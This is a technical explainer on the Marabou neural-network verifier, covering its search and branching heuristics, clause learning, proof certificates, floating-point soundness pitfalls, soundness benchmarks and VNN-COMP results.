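Gurobi can replace Marabou's own simplex engine inside DeepSoI, which can make the search faster. With the option --milp, Marabou instead preprocesses the query, tightens the bounds, and passes the remaining problem to Gurobi to solve as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable limited to 0 or 1 can represent the state of each undecided ReLU.

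Neither approach is best for every network. In the 2022 experiments, a mixed-integer encoding solved 673 of the 990 queries, while the best single DeepSoI configuration solved 730. The mixed-integer encoding solved more queries on the smallest digit classifier (77 against 70) but far fewer on one of the taxiing networks (40 against 71). Users with a Gurobi licence can reasonably try `--milp` when the default search times out.

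### Splitting the work between processors

One of Marabou's two parallel modes, split-and-conquer, divides the query into parts and gives them to different processors. The whole query is SAT if any part is SAT, and UNSAT only if every part is UNSAT.

As in the 2019 divide-and-conquer mode, Marabou divides any part that runs out of time and gives each piece a longer time limit. In the 2019 tests, the first limit was 5 seconds, each division produced four pieces, and the limit grew by half with each division. Time spent on an attempt that times out is mostly wasted, but Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) proved in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* that fewer than a quarter of the attempts on an UNSAT query time out if each division produces four pieces and there are at least four parts to begin with.

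Marabou can split a problem into pieces by dividing the range of an input or by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive. Dividing input ranges works well when there are few inputs, because halving one range tightens bounds throughout the network. In an image with hundreds of pixels, halving the range of one pixel tightens the bounds very little.

In the 2020 experiments, cutting inputs solved 175 of 180 queries about the five-input ACAS Xu networks, while splitting on ReLUs solved 170. On 300 queries about digit classifiers, splitting on ReLUs solved 203. Cutting inputs solved only 97 of these, even with eight processors, which was fewer than the 151 Marabou solved on a single processor. By default, Marabou 2.0 cuts inputs only if the network has at most ten inputs.

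In portfolio mode, every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed. This takes advantage of the randomness in DeepSoI, so it makes most sense when the user expects a counterexample and one lucky run could find it. Split-and-conquer suits long UNSAT proofs better because the processors share the work. On five hard ACAS Xu queries, its running time kept falling steadily as cloud workers were added, up to more than a hundred.

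### Choosing which ReLU to split

A good split produces two cases that are both much easier than the original. A bad one produces an easy case and another that is almost as hard as before. Marabou has several branching heuristics for telling them apart:

- **Polarity** looks for a ReLU whose input limits lie about equally far on either side of zero. For limits l and u, it is (l + u)/(u − l). Limits of −1 and 1 give a polarity of 0, which suggests a balanced split, while −1 and 9 give 0.8. It is cheap to compute and needs no history, so it suits the start of a search.
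- **Pseudo-impact** uses what DeepSoI has learned. Whenever DeepSoI tries swapping a ReLU's term, Marabou records how much the total violation changes, and it later splits on the ReLU with the largest running average. The estimates are poor at first, so the 2022 version used a fixed order for the top few levels.
- **BaBSR** scores each ReLU from its bounds and the constants in the network, using a cheap estimate of how much a split would help. It doesn't depend on random swaps.

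Lookahead branching, which Davis and colleagues added in July 2026, tries out splits before choosing one. It selects ten candidate ReLUs whose state is especially uncertain, although the paper's example formula, taken literally, would favour the most lopsided ReLUs instead. For each candidate, Marabou simulates both cases, makes a further split in each, and counts how many other ReLUs this settles. If the two sides of a split score a and b, the split scores ab/(a + b + 1). This formula rewards balance, since settling nine ReLUs on one side and one on the other gives about 0.8, while settling five on each side gives about 2.3. Marabou uses the same formula to combine the scores from the two levels.

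The simulations are expensive, so Marabou uses them only for the top five levels of the search and then returns to BaBSR or pseudo-impact. It also keeps any bound that holds in both simulated cases, since that bound must hold in general. With 30 minutes per query, Davis and colleagues counted these solved queries:

| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
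|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (activation patterns) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Over all 2,355 queries, the number solved rose by 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact. The 57% gain on NAP is exceptional and partly depends on the settings. With four of five alternative values for one setting, Marabou solved 36 queries instead of 47. Lookahead helps mainly on hard queries. It cut the time for one hard query from 538 seconds to 66, but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

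### Learning from refuted cases

Marabou can also save work by recording why a case failed. Suppose it refutes a case in which neuron 3 is active, neuron 8 is inactive and neuron 20 is active, but the contradiction depends only on the states of neurons 3 and 8. It can then skip every other case with those two states. This technique, called clause learning, is standard in SAT solvers, which work on true-or-false formulas. PICID adds it to Marabou for ReLU networks by connecting Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and using the proof of each contradiction to identify the splits that caused it.

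Not every version of Marabou has clause learning. The 2024 paper on version 2.0 lists it as work in progress, and Isac and colleagues present PICID as a separate tool with its own code archive. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* reports that by July 2026 the most recent version of Marabou included clause learning. A packaged release may not include clause learning, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

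That July paper adds a way to learn facts before any case has failed. Marabou fixes each undecided ReLU as active, then as inactive, and runs a quick round of bound tightening each time. If one state is impossible, the ReLU must be in the other. If one state forces another ReLU into a particular state, Marabou records the implication. It later uses these facts, called lookahead lemmas, to rule out cases and shorten the conflicts it learns.

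With a limit of 20 minutes per query, adding lookahead lemmas to PICID raised the number of UNSAT results from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu, from 102 to 137 on MNIST, and from 242 to 266 on SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks. But the number of SAT results on SafeNLP fell from 596 to 575. The paper attributes this to a change in the search order, which can make Marabou reach the case containing a counterexample later. The extra checks took 19% of the running time on MNIST and less than 3% on the other two.

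Conflicts can also be useful in later queries. If a combination of ReLU states is impossible for every image within 0.1 of the original, it is also impossible within 0.05, though it may be possible within 0.2. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues used this in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) to pass conflicts from one Marabou query to the next. In a search for the largest safe distance around an image, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. For queries that Marabou had to divide by cutting input ranges, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. The benefit was much smaller in a search for the pixels that determine a classifier's answer, where the average explanation shrank from 849 to 844 features.

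## Checking the answer and judging the speed

A run of Marabou can end with SAT, with UNSAT, or without a verdict. Users can check a SAT verdict in moments by running the network. An UNSAT verdict covers infinitely many inputs, so checking it requires a proof certificate, which Marabou can produce only with some features switched off. A run that reaches its time limit ends without a verdict, so speed determines how many problems Marabou can solve.

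### Checking a counterexample

The user should test the returned input on the software and hardware that will run the network in practice, because results can differ slightly between systems.

If the counterexample fails this check, the network may still be unsafe, since some other input might break the rule. A false counterexample can result from rounding, or from a softmax or a product of two variables, because Marabou has only a relaxation for those two operations.

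### Proof certificates for UNSAT

Marabou's certificates rely on the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, the lemma guarantees that one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0.5 ≤ 0. The multipliers are the proof, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition, although finding them takes a linear programming solver.

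In the worked example with x₁ ≤ x₂, the query requires y ≥ 0.5, and bound tightening has already established that v₂ = 0 and v₃ = v₁. Marabou then splits on v₁. In the active case, these constraints hold:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.5 ≤ y | 1 |
| y = v₂ + 2v₃ | 1 |
| v₂ = 0 | 1 |
| v₃ = v₁ | 2 |
| v₁ = x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |

Multiplying each line and adding up both sides cancels every variable and leaves 0.5 ≤ 0. In the inactive case, v₁ = 0 replaces the last two lines and the sum is again 0.5 ≤ 0.

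Marabou stores this more compactly. It writes the linear constraints as equations between variables with upper and lower limits, and records multipliers only for the equations. Here x₁ ≤ x₂ becomes s = x₂ − x₁ with s ≥ 0, and the equations combine into v₂ − 2s − y = 0. The checker then computes the largest value the left side can take. Since v₂ ≤ 0, s ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.5, that value is −0.5, so the left side can never equal 0.

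A full certificate is a tree that forks wherever Marabou split on a ReLU. Each leaf holds the multipliers for a contradiction. The tree also contains lemmas, which are bounds deduced from the activation functions. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The checker confirms that every fork covers both states of a ReLU, that every lemma follows one of a fixed set of rules, and that every leaf gives a contradiction.

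A search can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a proof of each step would use too much memory. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by keeping only two lists of multipliers per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one for its upper bound. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits in the search tree, and with it the size of the proof, can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A method that gave every UNSAT query a short proof would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in computer science.

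### How the certificates performed

The 2022 study tested certificates on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them and produced a certificate for each. Together the certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the built-in checker accepted all but 77. The failures came from 16 queries, one of which had far more than the others.

The SMT solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic, proved every one of the 77 failed leaves UNSAT in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even where its proofs were flawed. SMT solvers that are too slow for whole networks can therefore still check small pieces of them.

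Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking one usually took less time than solving the query. But the researchers had switched off the bound-tightening methods that proof production did not yet support, so the 5.7% doesn't include any time those methods would have saved.

Version 2.0 still supports proofs only for some of its features. Wu and colleagues list parallel solving among the unsupported ones. The certificates also don't cover preprocessing. In the worked example, preprocessing could establish v₂ = 0 and v₃ = v₁ before proof recording starts, and the checker would then accept both facts without proof.

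### More trustworthy checkers

A checker is much simpler than a verifier, but it can still contain bugs. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement called Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic. Imarabou is written in Imandra, a programming language that can also be used to prove theorems about programs written in it.

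They proved that Imarabou applies the Farkas lemma correctly, that a split covers both states of a ReLU, and that all eight of Marabou's ReLU lemma rules are valid. They left the proof that combines these results for future work. It would show that a query is UNSAT whenever Imarabou accepts its certificate.

Imarabou is also slow. On 90 UNSAT queries about a robot controller, it averaged about 106 seconds per certificate, compared with 0.05 seconds for the built-in checker. In the 2026 version of the PICID paper, Isac and colleagues describe Imarabou as the only formally verified checker for neural network proofs they know of, but say it is limited to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use.

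PICID, the extension of Marabou with clause learning, takes a different approach. It writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so that an existing checker called Carcara can read them. Carcara isn't formally verified, but it uses exact arithmetic, has far less code than PICID, and comes from a separate project. PICID can also produce proofs while solving in parallel. Isac and colleagues compared it with ordinary Marabou and with NeuralSAT, another verifier that produces proofs, on the 180 ACAS Xu queries:

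| Tool | SAT | UNSAT | UNSAT verdicts with a fully checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with Alethe proofs | 40 | 82 | 82 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 94 |
| PICID on 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 135 | 58 |

NeuralSAT solved every query, but it gave no proof for 55 of its UNSAT verdicts, and checking ran out of time or memory on another 22. Its checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. PICID did better on this benchmark for users who need evidence that others can check, though checking can be slow. With 16 cores, PICID took about 10 minutes on average to reach an UNSAT verdict, and Carcara took about 17 minutes to check the proof on a single thread.

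The proofs also exposed errors. On CERSYVE, a set of 20 queries about networks with 64 to 198 neurons, Carcara rejected two of PICID's proofs. On another query, PICID returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a solution. PICID had marked the doubtful steps in that proof as "holes", meaning unproven steps. A proof with holes is therefore incomplete, even if the checker accepts everything else.

PICID supports only ReLU networks and can't yet handle disjunctions directly, so the researchers had to split each digit-classifier query into nine. PICID's proofs leave out preprocessing, as Marabou's own certificates do.

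### Why a sound method can give a wrong answer

The proof that Marabou's search method is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but Marabou uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations can also matter. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

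A solver that repeats floating-point operations many times can compute a bound that is slightly too tight and discard a case that contains a real counterexample. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* how to exploit these errors by efficiently searching for inputs that violate robustness claims a complete verifier had made about a trained network.

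Checking a certificate with exact arithmetic can catch errors in the solver, but the verifier models a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results on a particular machine. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of the machine's operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier tested. Ordinary networks don't do this, but a user who gets a network from an untrusted source can't rule it out with a standard UNSAT verdict.

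For ordinary networks, a safety margin helps guard against rounding error. If an output must stay below 7, the user can query for an output of 6.99 or more. UNSAT then leaves room for an error smaller than 0.01 in the deployed network. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding error has a known limit.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples from any verifier. VNN-COMP, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, used to accept counterexamples that missed a constraint by a small tolerance, so it could count two contradictory answers as correct. For example, one tool could prove that no output reaches 7, while another received credit for a counterexample with an output of 6.99995.

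Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules for checking counterexamples in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The input must now meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output also meets its constraints exactly, they accept the counterexample as correct and count any UNSAT answer as wrong. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that answered UNSAT. They call this a compromise, since ONNX Runtime also rounds. Outside the competition, too, a counterexample that barely violates the property being verified is worth rechecking before anyone retrains the network.

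### Tests with hidden counterexamples

Some wrong answers come from programming errors, which are hard to find when nobody knows the right answer. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported every query in a set about vision transformers, a type of image network, as verified. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that problems with an external solver had made Marabou's results unsound.

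Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to be robust nearly everywhere else. They then ran strong attacks and kept only the 206 counterexamples that the attacks missed. Any verifier that returns UNSAT on a query with one of these counterexamples is wrong.

The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 wrong UNSAT verdicts, 10 on a network with tanh activations and 19 on two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in how it worked with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause remains unknown. The 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts, but it no longer supported vision transformers, so it was tested on only 186 of the 206 counterexamples. It also left most of those queries undecided within the 100-second limit, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.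 Neither version gave a wrong verdict on the ordinary ReLU networks.

Other verifiers had bugs too. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave wrong UNSAT verdicts on networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both used a library that treated two settings of this layer as always equal. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code.

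VNN-COMP adopted a version of the test in 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every query in that version is SAT, so an UNSAT answer probably indicates a bug.

### How fast Marabou is

In 2019 Katz, Huang and colleagues compared the first version of Marabou with Reluplex and two other verifiers, Planet and ReluVal, on 4 to 64 cores. Marabou has since replaced its default search procedure, so newer tests are a better guide to its current speed.

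Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, including robot controllers and image explanations. Each run had one core, 8 GB of memory and an hour of processor time, and version 2.0 ran without Gurobi. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries, and at least ten times as fast on 263 of those. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB, which makes it practical to run many queries in parallel on one machine.

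VNN-COMP provides the broadest comparison with other tools. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and teams can choose a machine with a graphics processor (GPU) or one with more CPU cores. Under the 2026 rules, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. On each benchmark (a set of related queries), the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a tool that skips some of them ranks lower, however fast it is on the rest.

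Marabou's best documented result was second place in 2023, when it was the highest-ranked tool that ran only on CPUs. It solved 594 queries, compared with 721 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses GPUs. Marabou's total may be too high because of the unsound vision-transformer results.

Marabou entered five benchmarks in the 2022 competition, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists eleven benchmarks for Marabou, ranging from ACAS Xu to image classifiers. Marabou is not among the tools in the 2025 and 2026 reports.

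In the 2026 competition, the top eight of the thirteen tools all ran on machines with GPUs, and the ninth ran without one. Marabou's developers said in 2024 that they planned to add GPU support for bound tightening.

On smaller networks, the gap between Marabou and α,β-CROWN can be narrow. SoundnessBench also includes queries without planted counterexamples. On networks with one convolutional layer and a little over 1,000 neurons in the layers after it, the 2024 version of Marabou proved 45% of these queries, the same share as α,β-CROWN. The 2023 version proved 7.5%. On networks with two convolutional layers, Marabou's share fell to 22.5%, compared with 32.5% for α,β-CROWN.

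### When to choose Marabou

Marabou is a good choice for networks with up to about a thousand ReLUs, especially those with few inputs, such as controllers that read a handful of sensors. In the branching tests, it solved only about half of the queries on the largest digit classifier, which has 1,536 ReLUs, though a smaller input region can make a larger network feasible to verify.

Marabou also suits queries that other tools can't express, such as those that link several copies of a network or constrain hidden neurons. If the network uses only ReLUs and the user needs a proof that an independent program can check, PICID is the better option.

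A GPU-based verifier such as α,β-CROWN is usually the better choice for large image classifiers, transformers, and thousands of standard robustness queries. It may be faster on small networks too. In the PICID experiments, which ran only on CPUs, NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, while Marabou's proof-producing version solved 127 with the same limit of 90 minutes per query. If a property fits into ONNX and VNN-LIB files, trying both kinds of tool takes little extra work, and a query that times out in one may finish quickly in the other.
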